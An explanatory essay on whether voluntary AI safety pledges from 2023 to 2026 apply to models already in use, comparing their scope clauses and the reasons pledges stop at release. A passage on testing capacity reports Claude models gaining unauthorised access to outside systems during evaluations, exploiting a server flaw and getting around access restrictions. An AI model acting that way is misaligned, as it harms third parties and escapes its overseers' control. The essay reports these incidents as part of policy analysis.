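# Can voluntary AI safety commitments apply to systems already in use?

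## What would it mean for a safety pledge to apply retroactively?

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company to follow a safety practice that no law requires. Most companies that make these pledges develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company might promise to check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, or to guard the model against theft. A developer usually already has models on the market when it makes a pledge. Whether the pledge applies "retroactively" to those models depends on which of at least three meanings the word is given, and each would require the company to do quite different things.

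### Pledges, laws, contracts and company policies

Developers have made most of their pledges to governments. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and when deploying them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul, but a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) found distinctive similarities between the Seoul text and China's own AI Safety Commitments.

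The newest American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page text, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Pledges can also be drafted without government involvement. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, wrote the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among the developers that had signed them by early December 2026.

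A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. Most pledges have no such enforcement. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can therefore stay out, sign and do nothing, or carry out part of a promise in a way that no outsider can check. They also see merits in pledges, because companies can try different ways of meeting the same promise, and one promise can work in countries with very different legal systems.

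Voluntary pledges often cover the period before a law takes effect. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the July 2023 pledge, the signatories said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had placed mandatory duties on developers, but the voluntary promises outlasted it.

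A pledge is more like a contract than a law, because companies choose to make pledges and contracts. But a contractual promise is made to a particular party, who normally gives something in return and can sue if the company breaks it. A pledge to the public has no such party.

Pledges are also easy to confuse with safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding on safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a first company piloted such a policy that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Several competitors may sign the same pledge, but each company writes its own framework, with details such as which test result calls for which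 precaution. The distinction is not sharp. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, counts both as self-governance and objects to both because the companies define the risks, judge their own performance and revise the terms unilaterally.

### From training to withdrawal

What a pledge can still achieve for a model depends on which stage of its life the model has reached. The first stage is training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in response to its mistakes. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's small processing units, and the model's behaviour depends on them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer has a strong financial reason to keep selling a finished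 model for as long as customers want it.

Testing overlaps with training. Staff or outside experts measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. The version they test may differ from the one customers receive. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) notes that the 2023 White House pledge left open whether outside experts would examine the model immediately before release or only some earlier version, and that it set no rule for how bad a result must be to stop a release.

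A model is released, or deployed, when users outside the company get access to it. After that, it is too late to test the model before release, but there are good reasons to continue testing, since results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use.

The developer then updates the system. It may train the model further, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, connect the model to new tools, or add filters that block certain answers. Customers may see the same product name throughout. Eventually the developer withdraws the model by ending access to it, typically once a successor is in place.

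Updates and withdrawal in this sense require a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model, so when the developer changes it, the change reaches everyone at once.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone can run or alter their own copy, and the old copies remain even if the developer publishes an improved version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore places much of the burden on choices about design and training data, because the developer cannot revise those choices after release and can trace copies only to a limited extent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove safeguards relatively easily, and that careful filtering of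 the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Some developers see the loss of control as an advantage. The French company Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that open weights let customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and build in the safety controls their own setting requires.

### March, July and December

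Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in March after some testing by its own staff. In July it signs a pledge to have outside experts test its frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological weapons, and to publish the results. In December the company still sells the model unchanged, and no outsider has tested it. Has the company broken its pledge?

A strictly retroactive pledge judges acts that were complete before the pledge existed. On this reading, the company's July promise sets the standard for its March release. Outside experts should have tested the model before it went on sale, and they didn't, so the company was in breach as soon as it signed. It can't undo that breach. It can commission the tests in December, and they may well turn up something useful, but people will have been using the model for nine months by then. It can also open its records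 from March or admit that it should have been more careful, but none of these steps can change the fact that the model was released without the tests.

Judging a past release by a later standard may still be useful. Someone deciding how far to trust the company might reasonably want to know how well its March release met the standard it accepted in July. The company might reasonably reply that nobody had set that standard in March. That dispute is about blame, and however it is resolved, the company has no testing duty left to perform.

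A continuing duty governs what a company does from now on with a model that it released earlier. On this reading, the July pledge applies to keeping the model on the market, regardless of how it was released. After July, the company must bring in outside experts, publish what they find and presumably act on it, by adding safeguards or, if those fail, by withdrawing the model. In the example, the company had done none of this by December, so it has broken the pledge on this reading as well, but here it could have kept the pledge by having the experts start in August. A sensible pledge would allow some months for the work, because otherwise the company would be in breach on the first day here too, if only until the tests were done. The September 2026 accord partly takes this form. As *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it, the companies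 are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during deployment as well as training.

The pledge might instead create a duty that begins only when the company changes an existing model. The company would then have no new work to do in July. If it plans an October update that lets the model browse the web and run code, outside experts must test the updated version before customers get it, which is feasible because the update has not yet been released in July. But the example includes no update, so the company can sell its untested March model in December and for years afterwards without breaking the pledge. How much the pledge covers also depends on what counts as a change. A further round of training surely should count, and correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions surely should not, but most real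 updates fall somewhere between the two.

*BC Court of Appeal clarifies scope of consumer protection amendments*, an article by the law firm Torys, defines a retroactive law as one that applies a new rule to past events, and a retrospective law as one that governs only the future but reaches situations that began before it. The case it discusses concerns a British Columbia law that made certain dispute resolution clauses in consumer contracts void on 31 March 2025, expressly including contracts signed before that date. The law does not void an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, if the dispute arose before the new rule took effect. Similarly, a July pledge can cover what a developer does in December with a model released in March, without anyone revisiting the release itself.

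The Canadian legal scholar Driedger used the word "retrospective" a little differently. As a decision in Canada's Federal Courts Reports explains his view, a retrospective statute changes the law only for the future but attaches new consequences to transactions that are already complete. Suppose the July pledge read, "From October we will not sell any model that went on sale without outside testing." The pledge would apply because of what happened in March, which can no longer change, but the company could still comply by taking the model off the market in October. This is a continuing duty, though a severe one. A pledge can depend on past facts and still be possible to keep, as long as the act it requires lies in the future.

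Now suppose that the company had put the model's weights online for download in March. A strictly retroactive pledge would still be impossible to keep. The company could meet part of a continuing duty, since outside experts can test its own copy in August and it can publish the results, warn users and stop offering the download. But it has no control over the copies that other people hold, so a pledge to repair or recall them would also be impossible to keep. A change-triggered duty may miss most changes to the model, because people who have not signed the pledge may now be making them.

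### What a company is free to promise

Many legal systems limit retroactive laws, chiefly to protect people who had no warning of the rule. Those limits apply to governments. A company can still hold itself to a standard it adopted late, because it consents to the standard and bears the burden itself. It could sign any of the three versions of the July pledge. Even the strictly retroactive version can be meaningful if the company adds something it can still do, such as publishing a frank comparison of the March release with the July standard.

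Contract law also allows retroactive dates, within limits. Adams Drafting's *If You Give Retroactive Effect to a Contract* reproduces part of a Missouri appeal court's opinion in a dispute over a loan. In December 2008 a US federal agency sold the loan to a buyer, although it had transferred its interest in the loan to a bank three months earlier. In June 2009 the bank transferred the loan back to the agency, and the two dated that transfer to November 2008, before the sale. The buyer argued that the earlier date made its purchase valid. The court did not dispute that parties can generally give their own contract retroactive effect, but it refused to let the date of one contract change a separate contract with someone else.

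By the same reasoning, a developer that dated its July pledge back to March would change only its own obligations. Anyone who had downloaded the weights in March would keep them on the terms that applied then. A company can also exclude its existing models from a pledge. The seven signatories of July 2023 largely did so by limiting their promises about particular models to systems more powerful than any then on the market.

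## What do the major pledges say about models already in use?

The July 2023 signatories excluded their existing models with a scope clause, the sentence in a pledge or law that determines which models it covers. Under this clause, which comes before the first of their eight promises, any promise that mentions particular models applies only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text lists GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google), Titan (Amazon) and the image generator DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) as examples of that frontier.

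Where the White House's July 2023 voluntary commitments "mention particular models", they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than those already released. This excludes GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan, DALL-E 2 and anything weaker. But some of the eight commitments mention no particular models, so the exclusion doesn't apply to them.

### The eight promises of July 2023

In the first promise, the companies agreed to have staff and outside experts red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope" for dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias. GPT-4 was excluded because it was neither new nor above the frontier. Deleting the scope clause would not have changed this, since the promise would still have covered only new models. The sixth promise, to publish reports on a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests, is similarly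 limited to new and significant public releases within scope. People who were using GPT-4 in August 2023 could therefore expect neither a test nor a report under the pledge.

In the third promise, the companies agreed to limit access to model weights to staff who need it, store the weights securely and watch for insider threats, but only for "unreleased" weights of models in scope. "Unreleased" can be read as covering any weights the company has not made public, even if the model is in use. A company can sell access to a hosted model for years without releasing its weights, and the stated aim is to prevent "unsanctioned release", which must mean release of the weights. On this reading, the company has to guard a hosted model's weights for as long as it keeps them private, and only open-weight models lose this protection at launch. This makes more sense than ending protection for every model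 at launch, because a thief gains as much from the weights of a model on sale as from those of a model due next week. The scope clause excludes GPT-4 on either reading.

The fourth promise, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, clearly extends past launch. The signatories acknowledged that systems may still have vulnerabilities after thorough red-teaming. They agreed either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for systems "within scope", or to add "AI systems" to their existing bug bounty programmes. The promise does not use the word "new", and the second option does not repeat the words "within scope". A company could therefore use that option to cover its old models too, though it would be a stretch to say that it has to.

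The fifth promise concerns watermarks, which here are signals in a picture or recording that identify the service or model that made it. This promise has its own cut-off, since it covers only publicly available systems within scope that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system. If a company launched a frontier image generator in September 2023 and finished its watermarking system in November, it would never have to apply the watermark to that generator, even though the generator is in scope and in use. The company also has little reason to finish quickly, because every system it launches in the meantime is exempt.

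The promises on information sharing and on research into societal risks do not refer to any particular model, so the scope clause does not restrict them. On information sharing, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum on safety standards, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. If users had found a way past GPT-4's safeguards in August 2023, OpenAI could not have cited the scope clause to justify keeping this from the forum. But it was firmly obliged only to take part in a forum that "can facilitate" such exchanges. On societal risks, the companies promised research on bias and privacy and proactive work on managing AI's risks. That surely includes the risks of models already on the market, but the promise is so general that a company could hardly break it.

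The last of the eight commitments is to develop and deploy frontier systems for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and it sets no safety condition for any model. The pledge therefore applies to GPT-4 only through its vaguest promises.

### Which frontier is the "current" one?

The word "current" in the scope clause could refer to the frontier on the day of signing or on the day someone applies the pledge.

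A 2025 model could outperform the GPT-4 of July 2023 but fall short of a competitor's best. The pledge covers this model if the threshold is fixed at the July 2023 level, but not if the threshold rises with the best model on the market. Under a rising threshold, a company that always came second could release models for years without having to test or report on any of them. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models as ordinary products surpass it.

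The "current" frontier is probably better read as fixed than as moving with each new release, though a company could make a respectable case for the moving reading. The signatories meant their promises to last until regulations replaced them, and a promise of indefinite length about the "current" frontier would naturally follow that frontier as it advances. They also offered the five model names only as examples. But under a strict moving reading, every model would fall out of scope on its release day, because it would become one of the "currently released models" and no model is more powerful than itself. The bounties for systems within scope would then apply to almost nothing. Comparing each model with the frontier once, at release, and keeping it in scope from then on would solve this problem, but the text contains no such rule. The fixed reading doesn't need one, and it explains why the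 drafters listed products by name.

The choice of reading makes no difference for the models of July 2023. GPT-4 was not more powerful than that month's frontier, and the frontier has since moved further beyond it. Both readings also exclude a model that is weaker overall but unusually capable in one dangerous area, such as biology, because the test is "overall" power. The text does not define how to measure overall power.

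### The September 2023 version

The companies that joined in September 2023 signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which drops the five product names. It covers only models that beat the signatory's own "current most advanced model". Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders would have promised no test or report for a new model still weaker than GPT-4. Under the September wording, it promises both if the model is its best so far and the release is a major one.

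The September wording still excludes existing models, because no model a company has already made can be more powerful than the best one it has made. It may even exclude slightly more than the July wording. The July examples refer to released models, so a company that had finished a stronger model but not yet launched it would have had to test it. The September wording sets the threshold at the best model the company has "produced", launched or not. A company could therefore treat its finished but unreleased model as the threshold and launch it without the promised red-teaming, though probably no one intended this.

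The eight promises are otherwise nearly unchanged. They keep the words "new" and "unreleased" and the watermarking cut-off. The drafters added some qualifications. For example, signatories need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they may red-team and share information in ways that respect their contracts and privacy law.

### Seoul, 2024: models that match the best

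The pledge that sixteen organisations made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 has a very different scope clause. All its references to models are to frontier AI only, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

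The 2023 commitments covered only models more capable than the current frontier. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 also covered models that "match" the frontier, which included the most advanced models already available. A company selling one of those models had it in scope from the first day, and the definition does not depend on when a model was released.

The duties in the Seoul pledge also fit models already in use. Signatories agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", both before and after deployment. They agreed to set thresholds, levels of severe risk that they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close a model comes to them. They also agreed to have processes for checking whether their safeguards still work and for finding more "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Suppose a company's threshold is giving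 a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and its released model falls well short of that. A few months later, outsiders show that the same model comes much closer when connected to a new search tool. The 2023 pledge would not require a new assessment, at least if the model was already on sale when the company signed. Under the Seoul pledge, the company would have to take the finding into account and perhaps add safeguards.

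The pledge is less clear about what happens if the safeguards fail. In the extreme, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", but the text contains no explicit duty to withdraw a model. Whether the promise covers models already in use depends largely on whether "deploy" means only the launch or the whole period of service. The second reading is natural for a hosted model, because the developer still answers every request. Lifecycle assessments would also lose much of their point if the worst possible result had no consequence after launch. But a company that takes "deploy" to mean launch could keep the model in service and say it had kept the pledge. The safety frameworks that companies wrote to meet the pledge may show how they interpret it.

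The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of best practices that closely follows the eight promises of 2023. Unlike those promises, the list doesn't limit red-teaming and public reports to new releases, but it still uses the word "unreleased" for model weights.

The weakness of the Seoul definition is that a model can stop meeting it without changing. A model that matched the best in May 2024 may no longer do so a year later, after competitors have moved ahead. The duties to monitor it and keep its risks below the thresholds then appear to lapse, even if it has as many users as before. This is odd, because the thresholds concern how much harm a model could do, not how it ranks. A model that can help someone make a weapon does not lose that ability when a competitor launches a better one. In defence of the definition, a person with bad intentions would usually prefer the strongest model available,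 so an older one adds less danger than it once did, but only if the newer model's safeguards are no harder to defeat.

A signatory could avoid the problem by ranking each model once, when it deploys the model or signs the pledge, and treating it as frontier AI until withdrawal. The promise of assessment across the lifecycle supports this approach, because assessment could otherwise end when a competitor released a better model, even if the older one was still in use. But the definition is in the present tense and has no rule that a model once covered stays covered. It also excludes even the newest release from a company whose best model doesn't match the leaders' models.

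### The Joint Commitment of 2026

Duball calls the White House accord of 29 September 2026 the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but it also has a title containing the words "Super Intelligence". That title does not exclude today's products, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, rather than a term only for future machines that outperform people at everything.

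The accord is addressed to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and Mascellino's account of the text includes no list of excluded products, no cut-off date and no restriction to new models. Companies are to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

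All of these duties apply to the company, whereas most of the specific promises of 2023 applied to individual releases. A signatory with a frontier model in service on 29 September was already deploying it, and could exclude that model only by reading the word "new" into the accord. The accord therefore seems to cover existing frontier models as a continuing duty. However, the auditor examines whether the company's controls work, and could do so without testing every model on sale. Mascellino also reports no definition of a frontier model, so a company might argue, as under the Seoul pledge, that an ageing model has stopped being one.

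The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines its AI task force had agreed with the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work, and LaCasse notes that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

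These dates set deadlines for a company to have staff, an auditor and a set of standards, but not for any particular model to pass a check. A company could meet the January deadline with standards that cover every model it then has on sale, or only the next one it trains. The roadmaps due in December may show which of these the companies intend.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are broader still. King Charles met leaders of AI companies in September, and the Ditchley Foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. "Signatory" may not be the right word for the companies. LaCasse uses it, citing the BBC, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google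 DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only among the contributors to the principles' development.

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headline principles, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". They concern AI in general and contain no model names, release dates or capability thresholds, so they exclude no existing model. They also don't set developers a specific task to complete for an existing model. The "practical implications" that accompany each principle come closest to doing so. One of these, which Thesis9 reports from Politico, is that a human being should hear appeals when AI has played a part in the gravest decisions, such as those about health, justice and education.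 A hospital or court could arrange this for a system it already uses.

"Safe by design" is harder to apply to an old model, because its developer made most of the design choices before release. The developer can still judge those choices by the new principle, and the Ditchley Foundation describes the principles as "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices". But it also stresses that they do not prescribe a regulatory system. When John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles, he went further and called for clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, "from design to use and decommissioning", which would plainly include models already in use. But this is his view of what engineers should do with the principles, and none of the ten headlines is as specific.

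### Four test cases

A hypothetical company signs a pledge when its flagship, its most capable model, is already in use and among the best in the world. It later updates that model, then releases a cheaper one that is weaker than its best at the time, though perhaps stronger than anything it had at signing, and finally releases a new flagship. The table shows which of these each pledge covers. For the two 2023 texts, it includes only the promises that mention particular models. "Fixed" and "moving" refer to the two readings of "current".

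| Pledge | Flagship in service at signing | Update to that flagship | Weaker model released later | New flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | No | Only if the updated model beats the industry frontier; tests and reports also require a new release | Fixed: yes, if it beats the best models of July 2023. Moving: no | Fixed: yes, if it beats the best models of July 2023. Moving: only if it beats every model on the market |
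| White House, September 2023 | No | Only if the updated model beats the company's previous best; tests and reports also require a new release | Fixed: yes, if it beats the company's best of September 2023. Moving: no | Yes, if it beats the company's previous best |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes, but perhaps only while it matches the most advanced models | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it still matches the most advanced models | Yes, if it matches the most advanced models |
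| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Probably, as long as it counts as a frontier model | Probably, on the same condition | Unclear, because "frontier model" has no reported definition | Yes |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | In general terms, with no model-specific duty | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |

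## Why do many pledges stop at the release date?

The July 2023 pledge's drafters did not explain why it excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Six explanations seem plausible, and statements by companies or officials at least partly support three of them: checks are most effective before launch, testing capacity is scarce, and the models then on sale were too weak to cause severe harm. The other three are inferences about motives. Companies may have wanted to avoid disrupting their customers, they may have feared that promising to repair a product would sound like admitting it was unsafe, and the many rivals who had to agree on one text may have settled on the commitments that burdened each of them least.

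### Before launch, a company can still refuse

A company that finds a serious problem before launch can withhold the model without taking a service away from customers. If it finds the same problem a year later, people have already been exposed to it, and the remedies are more expensive. Withholding an open-weight model works only before release, because the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

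Officials and companies have both described safety as a condition of release. The White House announced the 2023 testing promise under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", reproduced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers how it meets its legal duties, that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough protection.

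This is a good argument for checking before launch, but not for checking only then. In the same document, OpenAI says that monitoring after deployment addresses many manipulation risks, such as the use of a model in influence operations, better than evaluation beforehand. That seems right, because an influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and weeks of posting, which a laboratory test doesn't have. The argument also doesn't justify ignoring a model launched before the pledge, since the company can still stop selling it.

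### Customers who have built on the model

Businesses write software around a particular model and adjust their instructions until it behaves as they need. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise toxicology reports, and the model's developer later adds a filter that blocks questions about poisons. The hospital's software may then fail because of a rule the hospital didn't know about when it chose the model.

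No company seems to have given this as its reason for a cut-off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, comes closest. It says that OpenAI's internal safety group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That line concerns safeguards in general and doesn't mention customers, so the explanation remains an inference.

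The objection also concerns how to change a model, not whether to examine it. If outside experts test the hospital's model and publish what they find, the software keeps working as before, and the hospital learns something it would probably want to know. Customers also put up with disruption already, because developers update and retire models for commercial reasons. The objection is strongest against a sudden withdrawal, which gives customers no time to switch. Except in an emergency, developers could avoid most of that problem by giving notice.

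### Too few testers

Re-testing old models uses staff and computing power that a company could put toward the next one. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and therefore needed "scalable" evaluations, which are automated tests that stand in for slower and more expensive ones. It planned to check these periodically with "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory biology experiments. This shows that testing resources are limited, though OpenAI did not offer it as a reason for exempting old models. The argument still has some force, because an expert's week may be better spent on a successor that will replace the old model in a few months.

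Automation makes it easier to review what AI systems have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January. The company found these in August only because it was assembling material for METR.

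Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A company can evidently review a vast amount of past behaviour without a huge staff. Reading transcripts is much easier than running a biology experiment, though, and these were mostly records of Anthropic's own tests and training rather than of customers' use. The first, hurried search also shows how easily a company can miss something. A shortage of testers is a fair reason to start with the riskiest old models, but a weak reason to exempt every old model.

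### Fear of admitting a fault

Companies may end their pledges at the release date because promising to repair a model they are already selling could lead a customer or a plaintiff's lawyer to ask what is wrong with it. This explanation is pure inference. Even if it is true, it will probably not be confirmed, because a company with this motive has little reason to announce it.

Companies sometimes admit faults in their systems, which is some evidence against the idea that pledges stop at release because companies don't want to admit them. Seven companies acknowledged in their July 2023 commitments that weaknesses may survive thorough testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions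 on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says it wants to publish such reports more often.

Still, it is easier to disclose a past fault than to promise to find and repair future ones. Anthropic could choose when to publish and could add that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". A pledge on existing models would require it to act on any faults found later, so the fear of liability may well persist despite such disclosures.

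Michael Depp of CNAS gives a more respectable reason for keeping quiet about some flaws. Users of an open-weight model have to patch their own copies, so a careless report may mainly inform people who want to exploit the flaw. That risk justifies reporting flaws carefully, perhaps privately at first, but it doesn't justify ending the search for them at launch.

### What rivals will sign

Suppose a government wants seven competitors to sign the same pledge, and one of them still sells a dozen old models. Re-testing them all would be expensive, so that company asks for existing models to be exempt. The others have little reason to object, since the exemption saves them money too.

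Something similar may have happened with open weights. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so. Ee and O'Brien observe that the companies reached no consensus, and the text says they will release weights "only when intended", without saying how they should decide. Existing models may have been left out of the pledge in the same way, but this is a guess.

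The scope clause had critics from the start. Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, pointed out in July 2023 that it exempted even new models if they were no more capable than GPT-4. He added that it seemed to leave out narrow systems, which do one kind of task well. To show why these systems matter, his colleague Caleb Withers cited researchers who had reversed the aim of an AI tool for discovering medicines and used it to find thousands of potential chemical weapons.

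Fist also defended the clause. He considered frontier models important to regulate, and the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build them, so their signatures were meaningful. Far more organisations can build narrow systems, and he thought it would be "near impossible" to get promises from all the relevant ones. On this view, a limited pledge signed by nearly everyone at the frontier is better than a broad one that most of the relevant developers haven't signed.

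That is a good defence of leaving out narrow tools and small developers, but a weak one for leaving out GPT-4. The signatories had made all five models that the White House listed as examples of the frontier. Including those models would have required more work from the companies already signing, but no additional signatories.

A pledge can attract more signatories without narrowing its scope. The Seoul pledge had more initial signatories than the July 2023 pledge and still covered the best models on sale, though the companies may have limited the burden on themselves by setting their own risk thresholds.

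### Were existing models too weak to matter?

OpenAI made the clearest company statement on this in April 2025. It said that until then, it had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their own limitations. Its tests indicated that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It was revising its policy to prepare for more capable models. If OpenAI was right, leaving GPT-4 out of the 2023 commitments did little to increase the risk of catastrophe.

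OpenAI set a very high bar for severe harm, which by its definition means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 promises also covered bias and privacy, and a model doesn't need to be especially capable to treat job applicants unfairly or reveal personal details.

The statement was also about to go out of date. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. A pledge signed now that exempts existing models would exempt these too, so whatever justified the exemption in 2023 is a poor reason to repeat it in 2026.

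A test on release day measures only what people can get out of a model with the methods of that day. Users can later get more out of the same weights by finding better prompts or connecting the model to new tools. Withers noted in the CNAS commentary that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a system's dangerous capabilities. One of his examples was a system built around GPT-4, a model the pledge had just excluded. The system could plan and carry out scientific experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons.

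### How much can a finished model improve?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains. Rather than running their own experiments, they took published results for a range of techniques applied after a model's initial training and converted the improvements into one unit, the "compute-equivalent gain".

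Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power *C*, and a new technique then raises its score on some test. Let *C′* be the computing power the developer would have needed to reach the higher score by training a bigger model instead. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

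Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. For example, the developers of Toolformer, a fairly small model, trained it further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This took about 0.1% of the computing power used for its original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times more computing power to train.

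Further training changes the weights, however, so Toolformer is not strictly an unchanged model. For a model that nobody retrains, the relevant techniques are those that work from outside:

| Technique | What the user does | Estimated gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Puts a few solved examples in the request | Above 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher in three examples |
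| Chain of thought | Asks the model to work step by step | Above 9 on many tests | About 10 times higher |
| Agent program (LATS) | Runs the model repeatedly, with memory and a chance to correct mistakes | Above 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |

None of the three requires training. A user with an ordinary account could try the first two in an afternoon, and even an eightyfold increase in the cost of an answer is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

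These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues could often calculate only a lower bound, and they warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Their estimate for chain of thought is probably too high, because the larger model in the comparison had been trained inefficiently, and other data gave much lower figures. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their products, so a user can't get that gain again with a 2026 model.

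The general finding has held up better than the figures. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it regarded any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use, because methods for drawing out those capabilities keep improving. It repeated the point in its 2026 framework, writing that such a test is not "a ceiling". So OpenAI, which stated most clearly that its models were too weak, also accepts that the tests behind that statement could not establish what the models might do later.

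To allow for improvements after release, Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which safeguards start at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. They cite Anthropic's practice in 2023 of counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. A large enough buffer at release might make later tests unnecessary if there were a known limit to how far a finished model could improve, but Davidson and colleagues found no such limit and said it was unclear how much total room for improvement remained.

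### Flaws, tools and numbers of users

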